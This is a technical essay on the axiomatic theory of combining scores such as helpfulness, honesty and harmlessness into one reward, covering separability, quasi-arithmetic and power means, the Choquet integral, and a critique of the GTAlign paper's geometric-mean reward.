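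The economist Terence Gorman proved in 1968 that if two groups of criteria overlap, neither contains the other, and each passes the test, then their union also passes. So do the group of criteria they share and the group of criteria that belong to only one of them. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) proves the corresponding result for gambles. In the running example, if helpfulness and honesty pass as a pair, and honesty and harmlessness pass as a pair, then helpfulness and harmlessness must pass too. Checking ten criteria therefore takes only nine tests, one for each neighbouring pair in a list.

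### From separability to a sum

Suppose a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, at least three criteria make a difference to it, and it covers every combination of scores within some range. Then it is separable exactly when there are continuous functions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ such that

$$x \text{ ranks at least as high as } y \iff \sum_i v_i(x_i) \ge \sum_i v_i(y_i).$$

Strict monotonicity makes every $v_i$ increasing. Debreu proved the result in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). Gorman weakened its assumptions, and Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) extended Debreu's version to more general spaces.

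Bergstrom explains that the functions are unique, except that one can add a constant to each and multiply all of them by the same positive number. So the functions have a common unit. The designer had to supply that unit in the last section, but here it follows from the ranking, because anyone who can rank every combination of scores has already decided how much honesty makes up for a given loss of helpfulness.

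With only two criteria, holding one fixed leaves only the other to compare, so separability again reduces to monotonicity. This does not guarantee that a sum $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2)$ can reproduce the ranking. Bergstrom's counterexample is the rule $U = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2^2$, which is strictly increasing for positive scores. It gives (1, 1) and (3, 0) the same value, 3, and it gives (3, 2) and (8, 1) the same value, 17. If such a sum ranked options as $U$ does, adding these two equations and cancelling would make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equal, but $U$ gives them 7 and 8.

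The missing requirement is the *Thomsen condition*: if $(a, t) \sim (b, s)$ and $(b, u) \sim (c, t)$, then $(a, u) \sim (c, s)$, where $\sim$ means "equally good". On a graph with one criterion on each axis and curves joining equally good answers, a sum exists when stretching each axis separately can turn all the curves into parallel straight lines.

A third criterion makes the condition follow from separability. Let $z$ be its score, and choose $z'$ so that moving from $z$ to $z'$ exactly offsets moving the first score from $b$ to $a$. By separability, this offset is the same whatever the second score is. Therefore

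$$(a, t, z) \sim (b, s, z) \sim (a, s, z').$$

The first score is $a$ at both ends, so replacing $(t, z)$ by $(s, z')$ makes no difference whatever the first score is. This gives

$$(a, u, z') \sim (b, u, z) \sim (c, t, z) \sim (c, s, z').$$

The third score is the same at both ends, so $(a, u) \sim (c, s)$. Continuity guarantees a suitable $z'$ when the steps are small, and a longer argument covers large steps.

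Two of the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. The ranking must cover combinations of scores that no real answer has, such as perfect helpfulness and perfect harmlessness in reply to a request for a weapon. Scores must also vary continuously, which grades from 1 to 5 do not. Wakker notes that for finite sets of scores, the exact conditions for a sum form an infinite sequence, with no straightforward way to test them. A designer with coarse grades can still use a sum, but passing the separability test does not prove that a sum fits the ranking.

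### From a sum to a mean

The additive theorem allows a different transformation for each criterion, and the total need not be on the same scale as the scores. A mean is more specific. Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently found the conditions for one in 1930, and Bruno de Finetti extended their theorem the next year. It concerns a whole family of rules $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, one for each number of scores, with $M_1(x) = x$, and has five axioms:

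1. Each $M_n$ is continuous.
2. Each is strictly monotone.
3. Each is symmetric.
4. If all the scores are equal, the result is their common value.
5. Replacing every score in a subgroup by the subgroup's own mean does not change the overall result.

The families that satisfy all five are exactly the quasi-arithmetic means,

$$M_n(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f^{-1}\left(\frac{f(x_1) + \dots + f(x_n)}{n}\right),$$

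with $f$ continuous and strictly increasing.

The most important axiom is the fifth, replaceability, under which replacing each score in a group with the group's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. For C, the geometric mean of helpfulness and honesty is 0.748, and replacing both scores with 0.748 gives (0.748, 0.748, 0.35), which has the same geometric mean as C, 0.581. A developer can therefore summarise a group of rubric items before combining it with the rest, provided the summary keeps the group's full weight. Averaging A's two high scores into a single 0.9 and then averaging that with 0.1 gives 0.5 instead of 0.633, because the 0.9 is counted once rather than twice.

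Replaceability and strict monotonicity together imply separability. If two subgroups are the same size, the one with the higher mean gives a higher overall result whatever the remaining scores are, because replacing each score with its subgroup's mean leaves the overall result unchanged. The theorem requires strict monotonicity, so it excludes the minimum, which satisfies every other axiom. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) sets the theorem aside because of this restriction and proves other versions for its own purposes.

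### How the proof works

The proof recovers $f$ by comparing every score with a mixture of the worst and best scores. This version follows Kiss and Shulman (2026), *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*. Let the scores run from $a$ to $b$, for example from 0.1 to 0.9.

The first step is to show that repeating every score equally often doesn't change the mean. The list (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) consists of two copies of (0.9, 0.1). Replacing both scores in each copy with that copy's mean gives four equal numbers, and the mean of equal numbers is their common value. So the long list has the same mean as the short one.

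Define $\psi(p/q)$ as the mean of a list of $q$ scores in which $p$ are the best possible and the rest are the worst possible. Repeating a list does not change its mean, so 1/2 and 2/4 give the same value, and strict monotonicity makes $\psi$ increasing. For the geometric mean on this range, $\psi(1/2)$ is 0.3 and $\psi(2/3)$ is 0.433. The second value is A's combined score, because A has two scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1.

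The next step shows that combining scores amounts to averaging these fractions. To combine $\psi(1/2)$ and $\psi(2/3)$, write the fractions as 3/6 and 4/6 and repeat each score six times. By replaceability, the six copies of the first score can give way to a list of three best and three worst scores, and the six copies of the second to four best and two worst. The whole list then has seven best scores out of twelve, so its mean is $\psi(7/12)$, and 7/12 is the average of 1/2 and 2/3. In general,

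$$M_n\big(\psi(r_1), \dots, \psi(r_n)\big) = \psi\left(\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_n}{n}\right)$$

for all fractions $r_i$ between 0 and 1.

It remains to show that $\psi$ skips no scores. Suppose it jumped from $y_1$ to $y_2$ at some point $r$. Take one fraction just below $r$ and another just above it, with their average above $r$. Because the mean is continuous, the mean of their two values is close to the mean of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which is strictly below $y_2$, so it is also below $y_2$ when the fractions are close enough to $r$. But it is also the value of $\psi$ at the average of the two fractions, which is above $r$, so it must be at least $y_2$. Hence there is no jump, $\psi$ extends to every number between 0 and 1, and $f$ is its inverse.

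Kiss and Shulman proved that the continuity axiom is unnecessary. Under the other axioms, a single gap would produce uncountably many separate intervals between $a$ and $b$, but only countably many can fit.

Designers can also use the construction to find their own $f$. They can ask which uniform score would be exactly as good as half the criteria at 0.9 and half at 0.1. An answer of 0.5 fits the arithmetic mean, 0.3 the geometric and 0.18 the harmonic. More questions of this kind fill in the rest of $f$.

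Unequal weights require giving up symmetry. Aczél showed in *On Mean Values* (1948) that another axiom, *bisymmetry*, then yields $f^{-1}\left(\sum_i w_i f(x_i)\right)$. Suppose two judges score an answer on two criteria, and the designer uses the same rule to combine judges as to combine criteria. Bisymmetry requires the result to be the same whether the designer first combines each judge's scores or each criterion's scores. Aczél also showed that the mean determines the weights completely and $f$ up to a change of unit and zero.

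### The mean and the scale are one decision

A quasi-arithmetic mean rescales each score by a function $f$, takes the arithmetic mean, and applies $f^{-1}$ to return the result to the original scale. The last step does not affect the ranking, so choosing a different mean is equivalent, for ranking, to rescaling the scores by a different $f$ before averaging them.

For the geometric mean, $f$ is the logarithm. The average log scores are −0.838 for A, −0.511 for B and −0.543 for C, so the order is B, C, A, as it is under the geometric mean. Two teams would be using the same rule if one described it as a geometric mean of scores and the other as an arithmetic mean of log scores.

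The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean depends on what equal steps in the scores mean. If a fall in harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.1 matters as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the arithmetic mean is right. A geometric mean would treat the first fall as about six times as large. If the judge already lowers the score steeply once an answer could injure someone, a geometric mean would penalise the same danger twice. The judge's instructions are therefore part of the aggregation rule, and revising them can change the rule even when the formula stays the same.

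All these means satisfy separability, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Homogeneity, covered in the next section, restricts $f$ to powers and the logarithm.

### When honesty matters more

Suppose two answers explain how to combine two products. Answer E is thorough but overstates how certain its claims are, and scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.6 on honesty. Answer F is less thorough but is clear about what is uncertain, and scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.9 on honesty. If the products are paints and both answers score 0.9 on harmlessness, a designer may reasonably prefer E, because a mistake would do little harm. If the products are medicines and both answers score 0.3 on harmlessness, the same designer may prefer F, because a reader who trusts an overconfident claim could get hurt.

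No sum can reproduce both judgements. The first requires

$$v_1(0.9) + v_2(0.6) > v_1(0.6) + v_2(0.9),$$

since the harmlessness term cancels, and the second requires the opposite. Changing the weights or the transformations does not help, so the designer has to reject every quasi-arithmetic mean, weighted or unweighted, or else change the scores.

Changing the scores is often the better option. The judge could deduct more from the honesty score for overconfidence when readers are likely to act on the answer, which would lower E's score in the medical case and might restore separability. The honesty score would then no longer measure honesty alone. Alternatively, the weights could depend on the question. Answers to the same question usually share its stakes, so a sum with a heavier weight on honesty could rank all the answers about medicines. But two answers about medicines can also differ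 in how dangerous they are, and these weights account only for danger that comes from the question. Totals for different questions would also no longer be comparable, which matters if training pools them.

The designer may still be able to judge some criteria as a group, separately from the rest. Bergstrom shows that a group of criteria passes the test exactly when one can first combine its scores into a single number and then combine that number with the remaining scores. Honesty and harmlessness might form such a group even though helpfulness and honesty do not. By Gorman's theorem, if two of the three pairs passed, the third would too. Since helpfulness and honesty fail, at most one pair can pass.

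### Rules that replace the sum

Decision theorists have developed several rules that are more flexible. The table applies four of them to the examples, with coefficients chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The last four columns give the results for E and F, first at harmlessness 0.9 and then at 0.3.

| Rule | A | B | C | E, 0.9 | F, 0.9 | E, 0.3 | F, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.424 | 0.442 | 0.447 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
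| Multilinear | 0.743 | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.666 | 0.699 |
| Ordered weighted average | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Choquet integral | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.840 | 0.780 | 0.510 | 0.570 |

#### Multiplicative and multilinear utility

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa began from choices between gambles. A group of criteria is *utility independent* if preferences between gambles on that group do not depend on the fixed scores of the other criteria. When every group has this property, the utility $u$ is either a weighted sum of single-criterion utilities $u_i$ or satisfies

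$$1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_i \big(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\big),$$

where the $k_i$ are positive coefficients and $k$ is a nonzero constant that gives the best possible option a utility of 1. With two criteria, this expands to $k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + k\,k_1 k_2 u_1 u_2$.

A choice between two coin flips reveals the sign of $k$. The first flip gives an answer that is either good on both criteria or bad on both, while the second gives an answer that is good on only one criterion, with the coin deciding which. Panchal explains in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* that preferring the first flip means $k$ is positive and the criteria are complements, while preferring the second means $k$ is negative and they are substitutes. Indifference means $k$ is zero and the objective is a sum.

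With $u_i = x_i$, $k = 7$ and each $k_i = 1/7$, the utility is

$$u = \frac{(1 + x_1)(1 + x_2)(1 + x_3) - 1}{7}.$$

For C, the product is 1.8 × 1.7 × 1.35 = 4.131, so the utility is 0.447, and C wins.

But the multiplicative rule does not solve the problem with E and F. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule still ranks outcomes without uncertainty separably. Unequal coefficients could break the ties in the table, but they would favour the same answer at both levels of harmlessness. Keeney notes that utility independence implies separability for outcomes without uncertainty. The multiplicative form gives up only the indifference between the two coins, and it needs few coefficients. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) sketches an application with six criteria to the development of Mexico City's airport.

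The *multilinear* form, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, include among the standard decompositions, is more flexible. It gives each set $S$ of criteria its own coefficient:

$$u(x) = \sum_S \pi_S \prod_{i \in S} u_i(x_i).$$

The table uses $u = 0.3x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.3x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ is helpfulness, $x_2$ honesty and $x_3$ harmlessness. The effective weight on honesty is $0.5 - 0.3x_3$, which is 0.23 when harmlessness is 0.9 and 0.41 when it is 0.3. The weight on helpfulness is always 0.3, so E wins the first comparison and F the second, as the designer wanted.

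However, the same rule ranks A first, because its negative interaction term lowers the score most when an answer is both dishonest and harmful, and A is very honest. Making honesty matter more in dangerous answers and ruling out very dangerous answers are therefore two separate requirements. The multilinear form is also more complex, since ten criteria can require 1,023 coefficients.

#### Weights that depend on rank

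An *ordered weighted average* assigns weights to positions instead of criteria. Sort the scores so that $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ and compute

$$\sum_j w_j x_{(j)},$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the minimum. If the weights never increase from the lowest score to the highest, the rule belongs to the *generalised Gini* family, which economists use to give priority to people who are worse off. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C scores 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.545.

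This rule violates separability. It ranks (0.9, 0.45, 0.1) above (0.6, 0.6, 0.1), by 0.365 to 0.350, but ranks (0.9, 0.45, 0.6) below (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), by 0.585 to 0.600. But it always ties E with F, because their scores are the same numbers in a different order. An ordered weighted average can respond to imbalance, but it cannot treat honesty differently from helpfulness. It suits a designer who objects to the sum because they want one bad score to count heavily, whichever criterion it falls on.

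The rule sorts scores from different criteria, so their levels must also be comparable. It is only partly separable. Among answers whose scores rank the criteria in the same order, it is an ordinary weighted sum. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, characterised sums on such restricted sets and warned that earlier work had underestimated how hard it is to move from all combinations of scores to only some.

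#### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral assigns a weight $\mu(S)$ to every set of criteria. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. The weights of two criteria need not add up to the weight of the pair. With the scores sorted as before and $x_{(0)} = 0$, the integral is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(x_{(j)} - x_{(j-1)}\right) \mu(S_j),$$

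where $S_j$ contains the criteria in positions $j$ to $n$. The rule goes up through the scores level by level, weighting each rise by the set of criteria that reach it.

| Set of criteria | Weight |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 |
| Honesty | 0.4 |
| Harmlessness | 0.4 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.8 |
| Honesty and harmlessness | 0.6 |
| All three | 1 |

In C, all three criteria reach 0.35, helpfulness and honesty reach 0.7, and helpfulness alone reaches 0.8, so the result is 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.545. The ordered weighted average is the special case of this rule in which the weight of a set depends only on its size, here 0.2 for one criterion and 0.5 for two. It gives the same results for A, B and C because the two rules assign the same weight to every set that these answers involve.

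They differ on E and F. When harmlessness is 0.9, E scores higher. Every criterion in E reaches at least 0.6, and helpfulness and harmlessness, which have a weight of 0.8 as a pair, reach 0.9, so E scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84. Every criterion in F also reaches at least 0.6, but the two that reach 0.9 are honesty and harmlessness, which have a weight of 0.6 as a pair, so F scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. When harmlessness is 0.3, F scores higher, because only helpfulness reaches 0.9 in E, only honesty does in F, and honesty has the larger weight on its own.

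The Choquet integral can account for both imbalance among the scores and interactions between particular criteria. Like the ordered weighted average, it requires scores on different criteria to be comparable, and it lets criteria be judged separately only among answers whose scores put the criteria in the same order. The effective weights jump whenever two scores change places in that order, so a tiny change in one score can alter how much the others count. Ten criteria require 1,022 weights, or 54 if the designer allows interactions only between pairs.

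For E and F alone, the multilinear rule seems preferable because it adds one interaction term to a weighted sum and has no such jumps. The Choquet integral is worth its extra complexity when the designer also wants a low score on any criterion to count heavily.

Any rule without separability makes the designer's judgements harder to collect. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out that people can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but struggle when processor, memory, screen and price differ as well. With a sum, an analyst can ask about two criteria at a time and ignore the rest. Otherwise, each answer may hold only for particular values of the other scores, so the analyst has to repeat the question at other values or assume that the interactions follow a simple pattern.

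## Axioms that pick one mean from the family

A designer who accepts the five axioms of Kolmogorov and Nagumo still has to choose the function $f$ that transforms the scores before averaging. The extra axioms below narrow the choice by fixing how the mean responds when every score changes in the same way.

The derivations all rely on the fact, mentioned in the last section, that a mean determines $f$ up to a change of unit and zero. So if $f$ and $g$ give the same mean for every list, then $g = af + b$ for some constants $a \neq 0$ and $b$, a result that *Entropy and Diversity* traces to Jessen and Knopp. To see why, let $\alpha$ be the function that turns $f(x)$ into $g(x)$. If the two means agree on every pair of scores, then

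$$\alpha\left(\frac{y_1 + y_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha(y_1) + \alpha(y_2)}{2}$$

for all transformed scores $y_1$ and $y_2$. So $\alpha$ takes midpoints to midpoints, and a continuous function that does this has a straight line as its graph.

### Homogeneity leaves the power means

Homogeneity requires $M(kx) = kM(x)$ for every positive $k$, where $kx$ is the list with every score multiplied by $k$. A mean is homogeneous exactly when multiplying all scores by the same positive number never changes its rankings. To see why unchanged rankings imply homogeneity, note that a list with mean $m$ ties with the list $(m, \dots, m)$. If multiplying by $k$ preserves this tie, the multiplied list ties with $(km, \dots, km)$, so its mean is $km$. The equivalence doesn't extend to the plain product, which ranks options the same way in every unit but isn't homogeneous.

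To find which functions $f$ are possible, fix $k$ and let $g(x) = f(kx)$. The mean that $g$ generates is $M(kx)/k$, which by homogeneity is $M(x)$. So $f$ and $g$ generate the same mean, and therefore

$$f(kx) = a(k) f(x) + b(k).$$

Adding a constant to $f$ does not affect the mean, so we can set $f(1) = 0$. Putting $x = 1$ then gives $b(k) = f(k)$. The left side stays the same if $k$ and $x$ swap places, so the right side must too, which gives

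$$f(x)\,(a(k) - 1) = f(k)\,(a(x) - 1).$$

If $a(k)$ is always 1, then $f(kx) = f(k) + f(x)$. The only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm, which give the geometric mean. If $a(k) \neq 1$ for some $k$, then using that $k$ shows that $f(x)$ is a constant multiple of $a(x) - 1$. Substituting this into the equation for $f(kx)$ gives $a(kx) = a(k)a(x)$, so $a(x) = x^p$ for some nonzero $p$, and the mean is the power mean $M_p$. The proof also works for scores that cannot exceed 1, because it needs only values of $k$ up to 1.

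Pasteczka (2014), in *Scales of Quasi-Arithmetic Means Determined by Invariance Property*, calls this a folk theorem and shows that it is enough to test multiplication by 2 and by every root of 2, such as $\sqrt{2}$ or $\sqrt[3]{2}$. If the mean scales correctly under these, it does so under every change of unit.

### A common shift leaves the exponential means

Suppose instead that the criteria share a known unit but their common zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same number $t$ to every score should then add $t$ to the mean. The same argument gives $f(x + t) = a(t)f(x) + b(t)$. Writing $x = \ln u$ turns this into the equation from the previous section, with $u$ in place of $x$, so $f$ must be either $x$ or $e^{\beta x}$ for some nonzero $\beta$, up to a change of unit and zero. The first is the arithmetic mean, and the second gives the *exponential means*

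$$E_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}\right).$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $E_\beta$ approaches the arithmetic mean. When $\beta$ is negative, low scores contribute most to the sum, and as $\beta$ falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score. An exponential mean with negative $\beta$ is therefore often called a soft minimum. At $\beta = -5$, $E_\beta$ is 0.313 for A, 0.600 for B and 0.520 for C.

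Pasteczka shows by example that testing one shift is not enough. Adding a small wave with period 1 to $f(x) = x$ produces a mean that responds correctly to a shift of 1 but can fail for a shift of one half.

The arithmetic mean is the only power mean with this property. Adding 1 to all nine scores in the running example changes the geometric means to 1.584 for A, 1.600 for B and 1.605 for C, so C overtakes B. If the judge chose the zero point only for convenience, ranking B first by the geometric mean has no firm basis.

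The exponential means have the opposite weakness, in that their rankings depend on the unit of the scores. Dividing every score by ten while keeping $\beta = -5$ has the same effect on the ranking as leaving the scores alone and setting $\beta = -0.5$. C then ranks first with 0.607 on the original scale, ahead of B with 0.600 and A with 0.596. A developer who copies a value of $\beta$ from another system needs to check that both systems use the same units.

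### Both together leave the arithmetic mean

The formula for the exponential means gives $E_\beta(kx) = k E_{k\beta}(x)$. Homogeneity therefore requires $E_{k\beta}$ and $E_\beta$ to be equal for every positive $k$. But for any list of unequal scores, $E_\beta$ rises strictly with $\beta$. So $\beta$ must be zero, which leaves only the arithmetic mean.

This argument supports averaging only when the unit and the zero are both arbitrary and all criteria share them. If the designer can say what a score of zero means, they have no reason to accept the shift axiom. If they can also say what a score of one means, they have no reason to accept homogeneity either, and may use any $f$.

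### Homogeneity and reciprocity leave the geometric mean

*Reciprocity* requires that inverting every score inverts the result. The power means satisfy

$$M_p\left(\frac{1}{x_1}, \dots, \frac{1}{x_n}\right) = \frac{1}{M_{-p}(x_1, \dots, x_n)}.$$

For example, inverting A's scores gives 1.11, 1.11 and 10. Their arithmetic mean is 4.07, and inverting that gives 0.245, which is A's harmonic mean. Reciprocity therefore requires $M_p = M_{-p}$. Since $M_p$ rises strictly with $p$ when scores are unequal, a single list of unequal scores is enough to rule out every power mean except $p = 0$.

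János Aczél and Thomas Saaty proved a theorem of this kind in 1983 for merging the judgements of several people. Saaty had developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare items in pairs and say how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose one judge says honesty is 8 times as important as helpfulness, and another says it is twice as important. The arithmetic mean is 5. If we instead ask how important helpfulness is relative to honesty, the same judges answer 1/8 and 1/2, which average to 0.3125, so honesty is only 3.2 times as important. The geometric mean gives 4 for the first question and 1/4 for the second, so honesty is 4 times as important whichever way we ask.

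Saaty (1999) lists the theorem's conditions in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. Each judgement goes through the same function, and an associative operation then combines the results. If all the judgements are equal, the combined judgement is equal to them. Homogeneity and reciprocity must also hold. Dijkstra (2011) notes in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices* that the conditions listed before homogeneity are essentially those for quasi-arithmetic means.

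Dijkstra also gives a proof that does not start from that family. If a judge thinks harmlessness is 3 times as important as honesty, and honesty twice as important as helpfulness, consistency requires harmlessness to be 6 times as important as helpfulness. Suppose a second judge's ratios are 1, 4 and 4. The arithmetic means are 2, 3 and 5, which are inconsistent because 2 times 3 is 6. To keep consistent judgements consistent, the merging function $\sigma$ must satisfy

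$$\sigma(x_1, y_1)\,\sigma(x_2, y_2) = \sigma(x_1 x_2,\, y_1 y_2).$$

Taking logarithms turns this into an equation whose only continuous solutions are linear. The function $\sigma$ must also leave unanimous judgements unchanged and stay between the two judgements it merges, so it must be a weighted geometric mean, $x^\theta y^{1-\theta}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

This argument is convincing for ratios because "A is twice as important as B" and "B is half as important as A" express the same judgement. It is much weaker for scores. Reciprocity makes sense for speed, which one can measure in seconds per answer or answers per second. But if an answer scores 0.8 on helpfulness, the inverse of that score, 1.25, does not measure anything.

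Saaty rejects the geometric mean for combining criteria. In his example, house A costs $200,000 and needs $150,000 of remodelling, while house B costs $300,000 and needs $50,000. Both cost $350,000 in total, so they should get the same score, but normalising the costs and combining them with a weighted geometric mean gives 0.256 for A and 0.272 for B. The example shows that the geometric mean is wrong when the criteria have a common unit and the total is what matters, but not that honesty and harmlessness have such a unit.

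Merging judges geometrically and criteria arithmetically can also pick an option that no judge prefers overall. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) gives an example in which three people compare two options, A and B, on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people prefer B by 2 to 1, but the third prefers A by 99 to 1, so the geometric mean favours A by 2.91 to 1. The second criterion is similar, with a different person giving the extreme judgement. On the third, all three prefer B by 9 to 1. Each person prefers B overall, but merging their judgements on each criterion before adding up the criteria makes A win.

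Forman and Peniwati accept this result when the group has agreed to act as a single decision maker. When people keep their own values, Forman and Peniwati recommend working out each person's overall priorities first and then combining them with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

### The minimum and the median

The minimum and the median satisfy both homogeneity and the shift axiom. Doubling all the scores doubles the lowest and the middle score, and adding 1 to all of them adds 1 to both. The result that only the arithmetic mean satisfies both axioms holds within the family of quasi-arithmetic means, which does not include the minimum or the median.

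The minimum is not in the family because it is not strictly monotone, although *On the homogenization of means* (2018) counts it as the power mean with $p = -\infty$. It also violates reciprocity, because inverting the scores turns the highest into the lowest.

The median of three scores also satisfies reciprocity, since inverting the scores reverses their order but leaves the same score in the middle. So it meets every axiom used to single out either the arithmetic or the geometric mean within the family. But it fails strict monotonicity and replaceability, the axiom that replacing each score in a group with the group's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. For example, the median of C is 0.7. The median of C's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, taken as their midpoint, is 0.575. Replacing both scores with 0.575 gives (0.575, 0.7, 0.575), whose median is 0.575 rather than 0.7.

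A designer therefore cannot justify the arithmetic mean just by saying that a change of unit or zero should not matter. The justification also depends heavily on strict monotonicity and replaceability, and a designer who thinks the worst score should determine the combined score will reject strict monotonicity.

### Weights and uneven scores

Replacing symmetry with bisymmetry allows unequal weights, as the last section explained. The derivations above still work when the weights are fixed. Homogeneity leaves the weighted power means, the common-shift axiom leaves the weighted exponential means, and homogeneity with reciprocity leaves the weighted geometric mean. None of these axioms helps to choose the weights. Saaty reports that Aczél and Claudi Alsina proved the corresponding theorem for judges of unequal importance, and he interprets a judge's weight as the number of copies of that judge's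 opinion.

Another axiom limits $p$. Suppose we take some points from a high score and give them to a lower one, without making the lower score overtake the higher. A designer who dislikes uneven scores may require that this never lowers the result. With equal weights, moving $d$ points changes the sum of the transformed scores by

$$\big[f(\text{low} + d) - f(\text{low})\big] - \big[f(\text{high}) - f(\text{high} - d)\big].$$

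This is never negative if and only if the slope of $f$ does not rise with the score. For the power means, the slope of an increasing $f$ is proportional to $x^{p-1}$, so the axiom requires $p \le 1$. For the exponential means, the slope is proportional to $e^{\beta x}$, so the axiom requires $\beta \le 0$.

In A, moving 0.4 from helpfulness to harmlessness gives (0.5, 0.9, 0.5). The arithmetic mean stays at 0.633, while the geometric mean rises from 0.433 to 0.608. The quadratic mean, with $p = 2$, falls from 0.737 to 0.661, so it is higher when the scores are less even. With unequal weights, the transfer has to keep the weighted average constant instead of the plain total.

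The axiom assumes that a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness are comparable, and it sets no lower limit on $p$. To choose among the remaining values of $p$, the designer has to state specific trade-offs between scores.

The table compares the rules with equal weights and three criteria. Every rule is symmetric and returns the common value when the scores are equal.

| Rule | Strictly monotone for positive scores | Replaceability | Homogeneity | Common shift | Reciprocity | Evening out never lowers the result | One zero makes the result zero |
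|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, always a tie | no |
| Power mean, $0 < p < 1$ | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Geometric mean | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Power mean, finite $p < 0$ | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Power mean, $p > 1$ | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Soft minimum | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
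| Minimum | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Median | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

### GTAlign's argument for the geometric mean

AI researchers sometimes justify a reward by listing axioms. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a way to train language models that treats a conversation as a game between the user and the model. The method scores each response on user welfare $U$ and model welfare $L$, and trains on their geometric mean, $\sqrt{UL}$. Model welfare here means a combination of answer quality, length, format and the quality of the model's analysis of the game, not how well off the model is.

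Zhu and colleagues impose three conditions. The rule must be symmetric in $U$ and $L$. The result must strictly rise if one of them rises and the other does not fall, and it must be zero if either is zero. They choose from the family of power means and conclude that the geometric mean "uniquely balances" these conditions and the needs of optimisation.

The second and third conditions contradict each other. If $U$ is zero and $L$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the second requires the result to rise, but the third requires it to stay at zero. The paper's proof avoids the conflict by checking monotonicity only where both scores are positive. This restriction is sensible, and Cousins makes it too, but the resulting condition is weaker than the one stated.

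Even after this repair, the conditions do not single out the geometric mean. The paper's proof shows that the third condition requires only $p \le 0$. Every power mean with finite $p \le 0$ and equal weights satisfies all three conditions, including the harmonic mean. These means can rank responses differently. If one response scores (0.4, 0.9) and another scores (0.57, 0.57), the first has the higher geometric mean (0.600 versus 0.570), but the second has the higher harmonic mean (0.570 versus 0.554).

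Zhu and colleagues also argue that the geometric mean is fair because it does not let either side's welfare vanish, which restates the condition on zeros. They add that it has diminishing returns, so improving the side already doing well counts for less, but this holds for every power mean with $p < 1$. They also point out that the trade-off between $U$ and $L$ depends only on their ratio, which is true of all power means.

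Adding reciprocity would complete the proof, though it is unclear what an inverted welfare score would mean. Allowing separate units for $U$ and $L$ would also lead to a product, but both scores include the same measure of answer quality, so their units are already related.

The condition on zeros also gives limited protection, because answer quality is only one part of each welfare score. User welfare $U$ is a weighted sum, with 0.5 for answer quality, 0.2 for length and 0.3 for not making the user wait through long reasoning. Model welfare $L$ gives answer quality a weight of 0.4. An answer with zero quality can therefore still have $U = 0.5$ and $L = 0.6$, for a reward of about 0.55 out of 1. On the safety questions, complying with a harmful request counts as zero quality, so good length and format can still compensate for it under the geometric mean. To prevent that, quality would have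 to be a separate factor in the product.

The model's instructions during training use another rule, in which the model writes down payoffs for itself and the user, roughly between −5 and 5, and chooses the strategy with the largest sum. Payoffs of (5, 1) have a larger sum than (2.9, 2.9) but a smaller geometric mean. The geometric mean is also unsuitable for negative payoffs, which the instructions allow.

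### What the experiment compares

Zhu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety tasks. They compared four rewards: user welfare alone, model welfare alone, the equally weighted sum of the two, and their geometric mean. The table shows the results for the last two, with the averages of $U$ and $L$ calculated from the published figures.

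| Task | Training reward | $U$ | $L$ | Average of $U$ and $L$ | Reported social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | sum | 0.292 | 0.626 | 0.459 | 0.426 |
| Mathematics | geometric | 0.417 | 0.611 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| Writing | sum | 0.397 | 0.780 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Writing | geometric | 0.465 | 0.753 | 0.609 | 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | sum | 0.618 | 0.798 | 0.708 | 0.701 |
| Ambiguous questions | geometric | 0.656 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
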